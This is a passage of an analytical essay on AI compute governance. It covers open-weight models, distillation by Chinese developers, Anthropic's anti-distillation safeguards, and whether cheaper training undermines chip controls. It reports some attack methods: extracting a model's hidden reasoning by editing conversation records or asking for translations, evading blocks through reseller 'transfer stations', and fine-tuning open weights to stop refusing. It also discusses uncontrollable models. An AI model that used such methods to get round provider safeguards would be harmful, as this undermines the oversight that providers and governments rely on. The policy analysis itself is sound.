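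The ratio *m* can also drop below 1. Nils H. Lehr, replying to Roodman and Bye, pointed out that AI companies have lost large amounts of investors' money, so part of the fall in price may be a subsidy to users. Another reader objected that finishing real work also takes retries, checking and a person's approval, which are probably getting cheaper much more slowly. Both objections seem right. A falling price is good evidence that more people can afford a capability, weak evidence about what it costs to supply, and no evidence that anyone could train the model with fewer chips.

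The main constraint on this route is the provider's consent. A provider can refuse a request, close an account, bar customers from a whole country or withdraw the model. It also owns or rents the chips that run the model, so a government that controls those chips has some influence over every customer, however little they pay.

### Running a copy of the weights

Someone who has a model's weights can run it without the provider's consent, and with far fewer chips than the developer needed to train it. For example, Epoch AI estimates that training Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from July 2025, took 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active for any one token. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, so Qwen3-235B needs about 4.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token. A 10,000-token answer therefore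 takes about 4.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and the training compute would be enough to produce about 11 billion such answers.

A training run also has to finish in a reasonable time. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, training Qwen3-235B in three months takes about 600 chips, which must constantly exchange updates. Running one copy takes only enough chips to hold the weights in memory and produce answers at a tolerable speed. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 235 gigabytes, which fits in the 288 gigabytes of memory on a single Nvidia B300 chip.

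The leading open-weight models are larger. The Chinese company Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, has released several of its GLM models with open weights. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that GLM-5.4, released in late November, was built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and that its planned successor, GLM-5.5, has roughly 3 trillion. The same outlet gives a rental price of $7.19 an hour for a B300, down from $7.72 at the end of October. The table below uses the $7.19 price and assumes one byte per parameter.

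| Model | Parameters | Fewest B300 chips to hold the weights | Rent per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1 | $7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | 2 | $14 |
| Model underlying GLM-5.4 | 750 billion | 3 | $22 |
| GLM-5.5 (planned) | about 3 trillion | 11 | $79 |

An operator also needs memory for the text the model is working on, and will often rent a whole server of eight chips, at about $58 an hour. Storing each parameter in half a byte would halve the memory, usually with some loss of quality. Either way, a small company can afford to run any model in the table, and to prevent this, a government would have to control chips even in single servers.

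Smaller models bring a capability within reach of households. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. But benchmarks may overstate these models' abilities. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* notes that heavily distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere. It also suggests that models below some size probably can't carry out varied tasks on their own, however they are trained.

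Chips still limit how much work someone can do with the weights. Generating 30 million long answers a day with Qwen3-235B would use as much compute in a year as Alibaba used to train it. Export controls can therefore restrict a country that wants to run a model across its whole economy or army, but do little to stop a small group that needs one copy for a few weeks.

When a provider finds that customers are misusing a model it hosts, it can change the model for all of them at once. But once a model's weights have been published or stolen, nobody can recall the copies. Everyone who has the file can keep running it, pass it on, or train it further so that it stops refusing dangerous requests, even if the developer takes down its download page or changes the licence.

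This danger already exists in practice. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, another of Z.AI's open-weight models, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Z.AI could try to block such requests if the model existed only on its own servers.

The scarce input on this route is the first copy of the model's weights. Only a few organisations can train a leading model, and nobody else can run it until one of them publishes the weights or has them stolen. After that, anyone with a copy needs only a server and someone who can operate it.

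### How far open weights trail the frontier

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones in capability by only four months on average, according to Epoch AI. The gap is 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag at around three months.

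The delay is longer on some narrower tests. GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index in October 2026, with a score that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Open models were also about seven months behind on a test of visual and spatial reasoning in which models work out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture.

The measured gap also depends on whether a benchmark's questions are public. *How far behind are open models* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on the private ones. Since developers can tune their models to public questions, the private benchmarks are probably the better guide. For a dangerous skill with no popular published test, six to ten months seems a more reasonable planning figure than four.

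All these gaps depend on companies choosing to publish their models. If Z.AI, Alibaba and the other main publishers kept their next models closed, the gap would grow every month even if training costs continued to fall. The gaps are also measured from when a closed model appears in public tests, and the laboratory may have had the capability internally for some time before then.

### How distillation works

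Distillation, the third route, uses a stronger model, called the teacher, to train a new one, called the student. The process has three stages.

The developer first collects outputs from the teacher. For a reasoning model, the most useful outputs are its chains of reasoning, known as traces. *Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026) used two open-weight models as teachers, Qwen3.5-397B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

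The developer then selects which outputs to keep, because a student copies its teacher's mistakes as readily as its successes. Griot and colleagues kept only traces that led to correct answers, about 283,000 from each teacher. Where a question has no single right answer, another model can score the responses.

Finally, the developer trains the student to predict the selected text, one token at a time. A developer who has the teacher's weights can do better by using the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. If the teacher gives token *w* a probability *p*(*w*) and the student gives it *q*(*w*), training reduces

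−Σ *p*(*w*) log *q*(*w*)

which is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. Suppose the teacher thinks the next word is "car" with probability 0.6 and "truck" with probability 0.3. The student learns both numbers from one example, whereas a customer of an API often sees only the word that the teacher picked. Copying through an API therefore tends to need more examples.

The best-known early demonstration had this advantage. In 2019, researchers at the company Hugging Face distilled Google's language model BERT into a smaller one, DistilBERT. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities with 40 percent fewer parameters, and training it took only 3 percent of the compute used to train BERT.

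That 3 percent excludes the cost of training the teacher. If training the teacher costs *T*, the total with one student is 1.03*T*, so any saving comes from sharing the teacher among several students. With *n* students, the average cost per student, including its share of the teacher, is *T*/*n* + 0.03*T*, which falls towards 0.03*T* as *n* grows. A student's developer who pays only for the teacher's answers bears a small part of *T*, and one who uses a teacher with open weights bears none of it.

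Distillation can also look almost free because the student has usually been pretrained already. Suppose the 283,000 traces that Griot and colleagues collected from one teacher average 5,000 tokens each, or about 1.4 billion tokens in total. Training a student with 30 billion parameters on them once takes 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10⁹), or about 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At the price Magic paid for its pretraining run, that costs less than $1,000. No inspector would notice such a run, and it falls far below every compute threshold in force. But someone had to pretrain the student first, which may have taken thousands of times as much compute.

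A good teacher model doesn't always improve the student. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that outputs from some teachers have unexpectedly made students worse, and that adding such outputs to a developer's existing training methods is a research problem. Distillation also does little to extend the frontier. It lowers the cost of matching the teacher's capabilities, but a developer who wants to go further has to find the improvement elsewhere.

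### How much distillation explains China's progress

Chinese companies have strong reasons to distil American models because US export controls limit the chips they can buy. For a review published in November 2026, Reuters read more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. These show that the practice has spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

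The cases in the review follow the same stages. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, producing 10,750 examples in two languages. They then used these examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In 2025, Alibaba's own researchers described a more systematic process. They had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training smaller Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because developers can use the result of one expensive query repeatedly.

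American companies and agencies describe distillation on a much larger scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It objected to copying without permission, but acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate method that frontier laboratories routinely use to make cheaper versions of their own models. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington research group SCSP, later added Alibaba and put the total at at least 44.8 million exchanges. All these numbers come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses.

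Sources disagree about how much distillation explains China's progress. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from three US security agencies, calls distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. It adds that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost is misleading because it excludes the cost of the distilled data. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed with the official, telling Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

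The dates fit the second view better. SCSP's chart of the Epoch Capabilities Index shows the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrinking from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. The campaigns date from "at least late 2024", according to the agencies' advisory, and most of that narrowing had probably happened by then. The biggest campaign in SCSP's count, Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges, ran from April to June 2026. DeepSeek, whose model brought the two countries closest, accounts for only about 150,000 exchanges with Claude.

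This doesn't clear DeepSeek. It could have used other American models, earlier campaigns may have gone unnoticed, and a model can learn a lot from a small number of well-chosen traces. But the advisory isn't careful enough to settle the matter. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until late September 2025.

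SCSP says that convergence does not establish causation, and that benchmark scores cannot separate the effects of Chinese engineering from those of distillation. In its chart, the gap was back to about 9 points by November 2025. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 158. Most plausibly, distillation has helped Chinese companies stay close to the frontier as it moves, especially in reasoning and coding, but played a smaller part in how they first caught up.

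### Control shifts to the teacher

Distillation weakens chip suppliers' control over who can reproduce a known capability, because a student model costs so little to train. But the student still needs a stronger teacher, so distillation doesn't remove the chokepoint altogether. When the only adequate teachers are closed models, their owners decide who can use them for distillation.

In 2026 those owners began to use that power more seriously. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that new methods have cut the data that distillers collect from Claude by around 90 to 99 percent. The methods mainly protect Claude's reasoning. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes an Anthropic test in which a student model trained on full reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified,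 a benchmark of real programming problems. A student trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8 percent. Griot and colleagues found the same pattern with open teacher models. Shortening the reasoning traces cut the training text to 12 to 30 percent of its original length, but students trained on the full traces were the most accurate at every size they tried.

Anthropic uses several safeguards to stop attackers from extracting its models' hidden reasoning. API accounts created after 31 August 2026 cannot edit the record of a conversation with certain new models, a trick that had helped attackers. Classifiers look for other tricks, such as asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language, and wrongly block fewer than one request in a thousand. Accounts that keep trying face tighter limits, and Anthropic now charges for the blocked requests. It has also banned tens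 of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after an attack began.

These results are encouraging, but they don't show that copying has become impractical. A student that learns only from summaries still does well on the coding test, and without its score before distillation, nobody can tell how much it learned from the summaries. A company can also count only the distillers it detects. Many distillers reach American models through "transfer stations", resellers that hide who the customer is, and the agencies' advisory describes systems that switch automatically to another pathway when one is blocked.

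Distillers are paying customers, so blocking them also loses revenue. Anthropic says it has turned away a meaningful amount, covering trillions of tokens, and warns that distillers will move to less protected models unless other companies act as well. Controlling access therefore depends on every provider of a good enough teacher model, whereas a single supplier such as ASML can enforce a restriction alone.

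The delay of Z.AI's GLM-5.5 is the first sign that such control can slow a major developer. The company missed its planned November 2026 release, and one person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. This is a single anonymous account, and large models often run late for ordinary technical reasons. If the account is accurate, a company able to build a 3-trillion-parameter model still depended on its American rivals' outputs.

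GLM-5.5 also needs a great deal of compute. The same person said that a new US rule on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres could push its release into 2027. Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to become a year or more if it loses access to those data centres entirely. Evidently, both companies still need advanced chips even with distillation. The computing rule took effect only weeks after Anthropic announced its results, so if Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to separate the effect of the safeguards from that of the rule.

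Open weights limit what any of these safeguards can achieve. Griot and colleagues did not need permission to collect their traces, because anyone can run both of their teacher models. Restricting access to closed models therefore protects only the capabilities that no open-weight model has yet reached. At present, those are the capabilities developed in the last four to ten months. Anyone can run an open-weight model that has the older capabilities and use its outputs to train another model.

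## Whether compute remains a chokepoint

If people can already buy, run or copy last year's capabilities, control over chips may look pointless. The argument for this conclusion has four premises:

1. A fixed capability needs less compute each year.
2. Small actors receive the same efficiency gains as large ones.
3. The danger lies at a fixed level of capability.
4. Governments cannot restrict the supply of sufficient compute any further.

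If all four are true, the chokepoint score falls, because more people can afford to train a dangerous model and nobody can stop them by withholding chips. Ansari describes falling compute needs as the most widely discussed structural threat to compute governance.

Hardly anyone disputes that the compute needed for a given capability falls over time, though estimates of the rate vary widely. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It tracked the smallest training run that reached 15 percent on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, after adjusting for lucky guesses. Among ten major developers, that run shrank 50-fold from January 2023 onwards, or roughly 6× a year. With small developers included, it shrank almost 8,000-fold, or about 60× a year. Both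 rates support the premise that compute needs are falling, but neither carries over directly to a dangerous skill, because 15 percent is a low bar and the figures leave out the compute used for any teacher model.

### Access and performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model what falling costs do for large and small developers. They draw a curve on a graph, with spending on training along the bottom and the performance of the resulting model up the side. The curve is

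*p* = *A*(*H*(*i*))

where *i* is the spending, *H* converts dollars into FLOP, and *A* converts FLOP into performance *p*. Better hardware improves *H* and better software improves *A*, so next year's curve lies above and to the left of this year's.

Every improvement in efficiency has two effects. A developer can get the same performance as before for less money, and the horizontal distance between the two curves is the saving. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect, because more actors can now afford that performance. A developer who spends the same as before gets more performance, and the vertical distance is the gain. They call this the performance effect.

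Suppose, for illustration, that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 10 points to a capability score, and that a dollar buys ten times as much effective compute each year. Three actors with constant budgets would then score as follows:

| Actor | Spending | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large developer | $100 million | 120 | 130 | 140 | 160 |
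| Small company | $10 million | 110 | 120 | 130 | 150 |
| Individual | $10,000 | 80 | 90 | 100 | 120 |

In year 1 the small company reaches 120, the large developer's score from the year before, but the large developer is now at 130. The individual reaches 120 in year 4. If a model with a score of 120 can help someone build a weapon, the number of people able to train such a model grows steadily, even though nobody has caught up with the large developer.

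In this model, efficiency improves by a factor of *r* each year, so an actor who spends *k* times less than the leader reaches each of the leader's capabilities log *k* ÷ log *r* years later. The individual, who spends 10,000 times less, is four years behind at *r* = 10 and about 8.4 years behind at *r* = 3.

Large developers increase their budgets over time. According to Pilz and colleagues, training GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020, and training GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. If the large developer in the example tripled its spending each year, it would score almost 135 in year 1 instead of 130, and the small company would still reach 120. Higher spending by the leader therefore widens its lead without delaying the spread of capabilities it already has.

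### Unequal gains

The example gives every actor the same gains in efficiency, which is unrealistic for two reasons.

One is scale dependence, since some of the largest software improvements help big training runs more than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues add that an idea of this kind may look unimpressive in a small experiment, so developers with little compute may fail to discover it at all. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version, in which capability equals

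min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *A* is the quality of the available algorithms and *T* is training compute. Suppose *A* rises from 100 to 1,000. A developer with *T* = 1,000 goes from 100,000 to 1,000,000, a tenfold gain. A developer with *T* = 10 stays at 100, because it never had enough compute to use even the old algorithms fully.

The same work also suggests a less fundamental explanation, which is that researchers may have found algorithms that favour large scale because their employers were building ever larger clusters and wanted methods to suit them. If so, developers who can't get chips may look for and find methods that suit small clusters. Restrictions on compute would then encourage research that makes the restrictions less effective.

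Scale dependence protects less than it seems to, because the actors who gain least from new algorithms are too poor to train anything dangerous. The small gains that Gundlach and colleagues estimate are for runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, which cost about three cents at the price Magic paid for its 2026 training run. At that price, $1,000 would buy 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 30,000 times as much, and a run of that size would benefit much more from new algorithms.

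The other reason is secrecy. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but published almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. New methods now spread mainly when employees change jobs, someone leaks them, or another laboratory discovers them independently. Some large companies also design their own chips and probably pay less for computing than outsiders do.

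Mertens and colleagues tried to measure the value of such private knowledge. They used a regression to separate the effect of training compute on exam scores from the effects of release date and developer. Progress shared by the whole field made training 7.5 times as efficient between the first and last parts of the period they studied. The differences between developers were larger. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently.

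Some of a developer's estimated advantage in these figures may come from distilling a strong teacher model rather than from private methods. Efficiency also varied within companies. Among the major developers' models, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, even after Mertens and colleagues adjusted for the developer and the date. If a company can't reliably repeat its best results, a single secret method probably doesn't explain its success.

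Secrets can still delay followers for a long time. If the individual in the example gains 5× a year while the leader gains 10×, the wait for the leader's year-0 capability rises from 4 years to 5.7. But the individual still reaches that capability, and the leader's rate of progress doesn't affect when. The second premise is therefore stronger than necessary. The argument only requires small actors to receive substantial gains every year, even if those gains are smaller than those of large actors.

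### Dangers at a fixed level

The spread of old capabilities would matter less if the serious dangers always came from the newest models. Heim and Pilz explain why they might in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*. A large developer is the first to train a model with some dangerous capability, and by the time a smaller company reaches that capability, the large developer already has a model with a more dangerous one. They call the time in between a critical period, when the large developer can warn governments and use its model to prepare defences. For example, it could find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

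*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) uses similar reasoning to support fitting AI chips with a secure processor that can prove to outsiders what the chip is doing, or block forbidden uses. One objection is that better algorithms will let people build dangerous models with a few chips outside the scheme. Aarne and Petrie reply that better algorithms usually improve the largest models too, and that the owners of the largest models can use them to develop countermeasures. They conclude that governing the "ever-moving frontier" is probably enough, without maintaining a fixed limit on capability forever.

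This reply works only if defenders finish before the critical period ends. In the numerical example, they have one year before the small company reaches the leader's capability and four years before the individual does. Open weights can shorten the period to between four and ten months. A defence must also reach the people it protects before attackers can learn from it. The Firefox fixes did not meet this requirement against GLM-5.3.

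Defenders have a much easier task in software, where a company can send a fix to millions of machines at once, than in biology. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model. Some biological models also need little compute. AlphaFold, a protein predictor from Google DeepMind, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of the compute for GPT-3. At Magic's price, that much compute would cost only a few hundred dollars.

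Superior models are also a poor defence if the danger is that people lose control of the models. A responsible leader might refuse to deploy an uncontrollable model, but falling costs would eventually let someone less careful train one. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) extends this worry to models that are not directly harmful but could speed up AI research enough to produce a harmful successor. Barnett wants governments to be able to prevent the training of all such models, and accepts that they would have to keep lowering compute limits as algorithms improve. If a single consumer graphics card could train one, compute-based control would probably become infeasible.

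Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that their scheme would probably exempt gaming cards, and that they can't rule out a serious threat from the small amounts of compute that would remain available. They consider such a threat unlikely because they expect malicious actors to struggle to obtain the weights of powerful models. This is the weakest step in their argument, since several companies deliberately publish such weights. Governing only the frontier seems sufficient for dangers that defenders can quickly fix everywhere, but not for those where one attack with an old model could kill many people.

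### Diminishing returns and cheap models

Defence by the leading developers also depends on their staying well ahead. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that they won't, because extra compute improves a model less and less. The title's "meek" models are those trained on a small, constant budget.

Their starting point is a scaling law for the best loss *L* that a developer can reach with compute *C*:

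*L* = 1.7 + 1,070 × *C*^−0.155

Loss cannot fall below 1.7, however much compute is used. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, a $1,000 budget buys 10²⁰ FLOP and gives a loss of 2.55. If hardware improves 1.4× a year and software 2.8×, the low-budget developer's effective compute grows 3.9× a year. The leader starts with the same $1,000 but also increases its spending 3.57× a year, so its effective compute grows 14× a year.

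Putting these numbers into the formula gives the following gaps:

| Years since start | Low budget | Leader's budget | Gap in loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 0 |
| 3 | $1,000 | about $45,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $1,000 | about $340 million | 0.09 |
| 15 | $1,000 | about $195 billion | 0.03 |

The gap peaks after about 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though the leader outspends the low-budget developer by an ever larger factor. It shrinks because the leader nears the floor early and has little left to gain, while the low-budget developer keeps approaching it. With an older scaling law, in which loss falls more slowly as compute grows, the peak comes after about ten years.

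The calculation is sound, but a small gap in loss need not mean a small gap in ability. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson give the example of elementary arithmetic, which appears in only a small share of text. A model that has learned the rules of arithmetic predicts text only slightly better overall than one that hasn't, but it can solve problems the other can't. They are also unsure whether the result holds for models that learn through reinforcement learning, which can acquire skills beyond imitating human text. This limitation is serious because much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning.

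The gap on MMLU-Pro between the best model overall and the best one costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens narrowed quickly. But a comparison of models by number of parameters, a rough stand-in for training compute, was inconclusive, and the gap may even have been growing.

### Bounded and unbounded measures

A year later, a group that included the earlier paper's three authors qualified the result. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether cheap models catch up depends on how one measures performance.

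Let *P*(*C*) be a measure that never falls as effective compute rises. Suppose the low-budget developer's compute grows by a factor of *a* each year and the leader's by a larger factor *b*, both from the same start *C*₀. Fogelson and colleagues call the measure "meek" if the gap

*P*(*b*^*t* × *C*₀) − *P*(*a*^*t* × *C*₀)

shrinks to zero as the years *t* pass, whatever the values of *a*, *b* and *C*₀. They call it "mighty" if it is not meek.

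On any measure with an upper limit, the difference between two developers disappears as compute grows, because both approach the same highest value. Exam accuracy, for example, cannot exceed 100 percent.

A measure without an upper limit is usually mighty. If performance equals log *C*, the gap is *t* × (log *b* − log *a*), which grows every year. If performance equals log log *C*, the gap approaches a constant, log(log *b* ÷ log *a*). Under a mild technical condition, an unbounded measure is meek only if it grows even more slowly than log log *C*. Increasing compute from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰ FLOP would raise log log *C* by only about 0.7.

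METR's time horizon has no upper bound. It is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that a model completes half the time. If a model fails at each of a task's *n* steps with a small probability *ε*, it completes the whole task half the time when (1 − *ε*)^*n* = 0.5, which gives *n* ≈ 0.69 ÷ *ε*.

The same pair of models can therefore converge on one measure and diverge on the other, as these invented error rates show:

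| Date | Error per step (cheap model, leader) | Gap in accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success (cheap model, leader) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier | 1%, 0.1% | 0.9 points | 69, 693 |
| Later | 0.1%, 0.001% | 0.1 points | 693, about 69,300 |

The cheap model has almost caught up with the leader on accuracy, but the leader's advantage in task length has grown from 10 times to 100 times.

Which measure matters for safety depends on what a dangerous model faces. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with chess. If two players have strengths *x* and *y* and there are no draws, the first wins a share *x* ÷ (*x* + *y*) of their games. Suppose a human champion has a strength of 1, a phone 1,000 and the best computer 100,000. The phone beats the champion in 99.9 percent of games, so the best computer can do almost no better against the champion, but it beats the phone in 99 percent of games.

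Similarly, once a model is capable enough to help a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, a better model may add little harm. Cheap models will eventually cross that fixed threshold too. An attack on a computer network with active AI defences is more like a match between two chess programs, so the side with more compute may have a lasting advantage. The third premise is therefore true of harms with a fixed threshold, but much less true of contests against improving opponents.

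Even with a bounded measure, catching up can take a long time. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that a developer on a constant budget advances through the same capabilities at about 55 percent of the frontier's speed. If both start together, the developer reaches the frontier's two-year capabilities after about 3.6 years and its five-year capabilities after about 9.1. The wait grows from 1.6 years to 4.1 because the leader's rising spending makes each new capability more expensive to reproduce. Open weights or distillation can shorten these waits drastically.

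### Few factories, many chips

The fourth premise, that governments can't restrict supply any further, rests on a confusion between making chips and owning them. Manufacturing is still highly concentrated around TSMC and ASML. Barnett points out that only a handful of suppliers make high-bandwidth memory, another essential component, and that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. A government with influence over these companies can still limit who gets next year's chips.

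Chips already in use are much harder to control. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total sold by January 2026 at the equivalent of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI also estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025. In October, Epoch AI (2026) reported that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 Google-designed TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s.

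Ownership of this growing stock has become more concentrated. The five largest cloud companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. But everyone else still held more than 4 million of the 15 million H100-equivalents.

Training a model takes a tiny part of that remainder. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 3,200 of them for three months, or one in every 4,700 in the world. If the compute needed for the same capability falls only 3× a year while the world's stock grows 2.5× a year, then after three years the run needs about 120 chips out of some 230 million, or one in two million. If the compute needed falls 10× a year, the run needs three chips. A government would then have to account for practically every chip to deny a determined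 group this capability.

If the world's computing power grows 2.5× a year, chips not yet bought will make up about 84 percent of it in two years. Rules that apply only to new chips would therefore soon cover most of the hardware that matters for the largest training runs.

Barnett proposes that governments require new chips to confirm their location before they work, limit exports of chipmaking equipment, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power from large data centres instead of owning it. Barnett also argues that governments should act early, because it would be difficult to track down chips that had already spread and almost impossible to undo progress in algorithms.

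Aarne and Petrie observe that when the United States tightened its definition of restricted AI chips in October 2023, widespread smuggling replaced legal ways around the rule. Smugglers can easily supply the 120 chips in the example. Supplying the hundreds of thousands in a frontier cluster would be much harder, especially as the buyer would need new ones every few years to keep up. So the fourth premise is close to true for an old capability but false for the frontier.

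### Whether cheaper AI raises demand for chips

If each task needs less compute, the world might eventually need fewer chips, and restricting them would then have less effect. In early 2025, many commentators predicted that demand for chips would fall, after DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models.

Others, including Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella, replied by citing the Jevons paradox, the observation that people sometimes use more of a resource in total when they learn to use it more efficiently. An essay from Epoch AI warns against treating this as a law. More efficient use of water has often increased total consumption, while more efficient cars have mostly just made driving cheaper.

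Whether total compute use rises or falls as efficiency improves depends on how strongly buyers respond to lower prices. Suppose efficiency improves by a factor of *r*, the price of AI work falls by the same factor, and the amount people buy rises by a factor of *r*^*e*. Total compute use changes by a factor of *r*^(*e* − 1). With *r* = 10, it doubles if *e* is 1.3 and halves if *e* is 0.7.

An Epoch AI essay notes that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms became far more efficient. The essay goes too far in treating this as a direct contradiction of the view that efficiency reduces spending, since spending could have grown for other reasons, and perhaps even faster without the efficiency gains. Still, any reduction in demand was small compared with everything pushing demand up.

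Greater efficiency will probably also raise demand for compute for now. Most of DeepSeek's improvements to V3 should work at larger scales too, which would make very large training runs more rewarding. Cheaper AI can also replace other things businesses buy, especially human labor. In the United States, wages and other pay make up about 60 percent of the economy, while computing hardware makes up about 0.6 percent. If AI could do all human jobs, spending on compute might grow a hundredfold as a share of the economy.

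The history of ordinary computers suggests that such growth can end. The cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computing rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1 percent of the American economy in 2000. That share then fell because most people who wanted a computer already had one. Demand for AI could level off in the same way if AI systems stopped gaining useful new abilities.

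A rebound in demand helps preserve control over the frontier while making older capabilities easier to reproduce. Leading developers compete for the output of a few factories, which gives whoever controls those factories more power over the developers. But the factories respond to the demand by making more chips, and some of these end up with owners whom no government is watching.

### Two scores

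GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Pilz and colleagues. At its release, its level of capability had the same chokepoint score as the frontier, medium to high. If the compute needed to match it has fallen 3× a year since then, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP has shrunk to about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which takes around 50 H100s for three months and costs about $500,000 at Magic's price. If it has fallen 10× a year, a single H100 is enough and the cost is about $6,000. The estimate of 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP is probably too high, since Magic used a run of almost exactly that size to match the loss of a much newer base model.

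| What the score covers | March 2023 | December 2026 | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matching GPT-4 | Medium to high | Low | Has already fallen |
| Training at the frontier | Medium to high | Medium to high | Roughly steady |

The score for matching GPT-4 is low, even though the same few companies still make the chips, because a builder can use older or second-hand chips, rent a few from one of many owners, or download a model instead of training one. The score for newer capabilities will probably fall too, at a speed that depends on *r* and on whether somebody publishes the weights.

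None of these alternatives is good enough at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of the best models' performance to compute, a share that rose over the period they studied. They may overstate the growth in compute, because their comparison starts with Meta's Llama 2 70B rather than GPT-4, which was stronger and already available. Their data also end before reasoning models became dominant. But the leading developers keep spending on huge clusters, which is good evidence that they know of no adequate substitute.

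The frontier score would fall if a second supply chain began to produce competitive chips in large numbers, or if the leaders stopped outspending everyone else. Fogelson and colleagues point out that spending can grow exponentially only while revenue grows fast enough to pay for it. If revenue falls behind, smaller developers will close the gap in compute itself, and many other organisations will be able to buy enough chips for the largest training runs.

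## Whether compliance remains verifiable

In an agreement between countries that already own large numbers of chips, each side has to be confident that the other is complying, because cutting off supply can't enforce the rules. Falling compute needs change what an outsider can detect.

### What a verifier has to establish

A verifier, meaning whoever checks compliance, may need to establish four things:

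- where the chips are
- how large each cluster is
- whether a cluster is training models or running them
- what it is training

Cheaper compute makes it harder to account for the location of chips because smaller groups of chips start to matter, even though a single chip is no easier to hide. If a forbidden model takes 100,000 chips to train, losing track of 1,000 is a bookkeeping problem, but once training takes only 1,000, the missing chips are enough for a violation.

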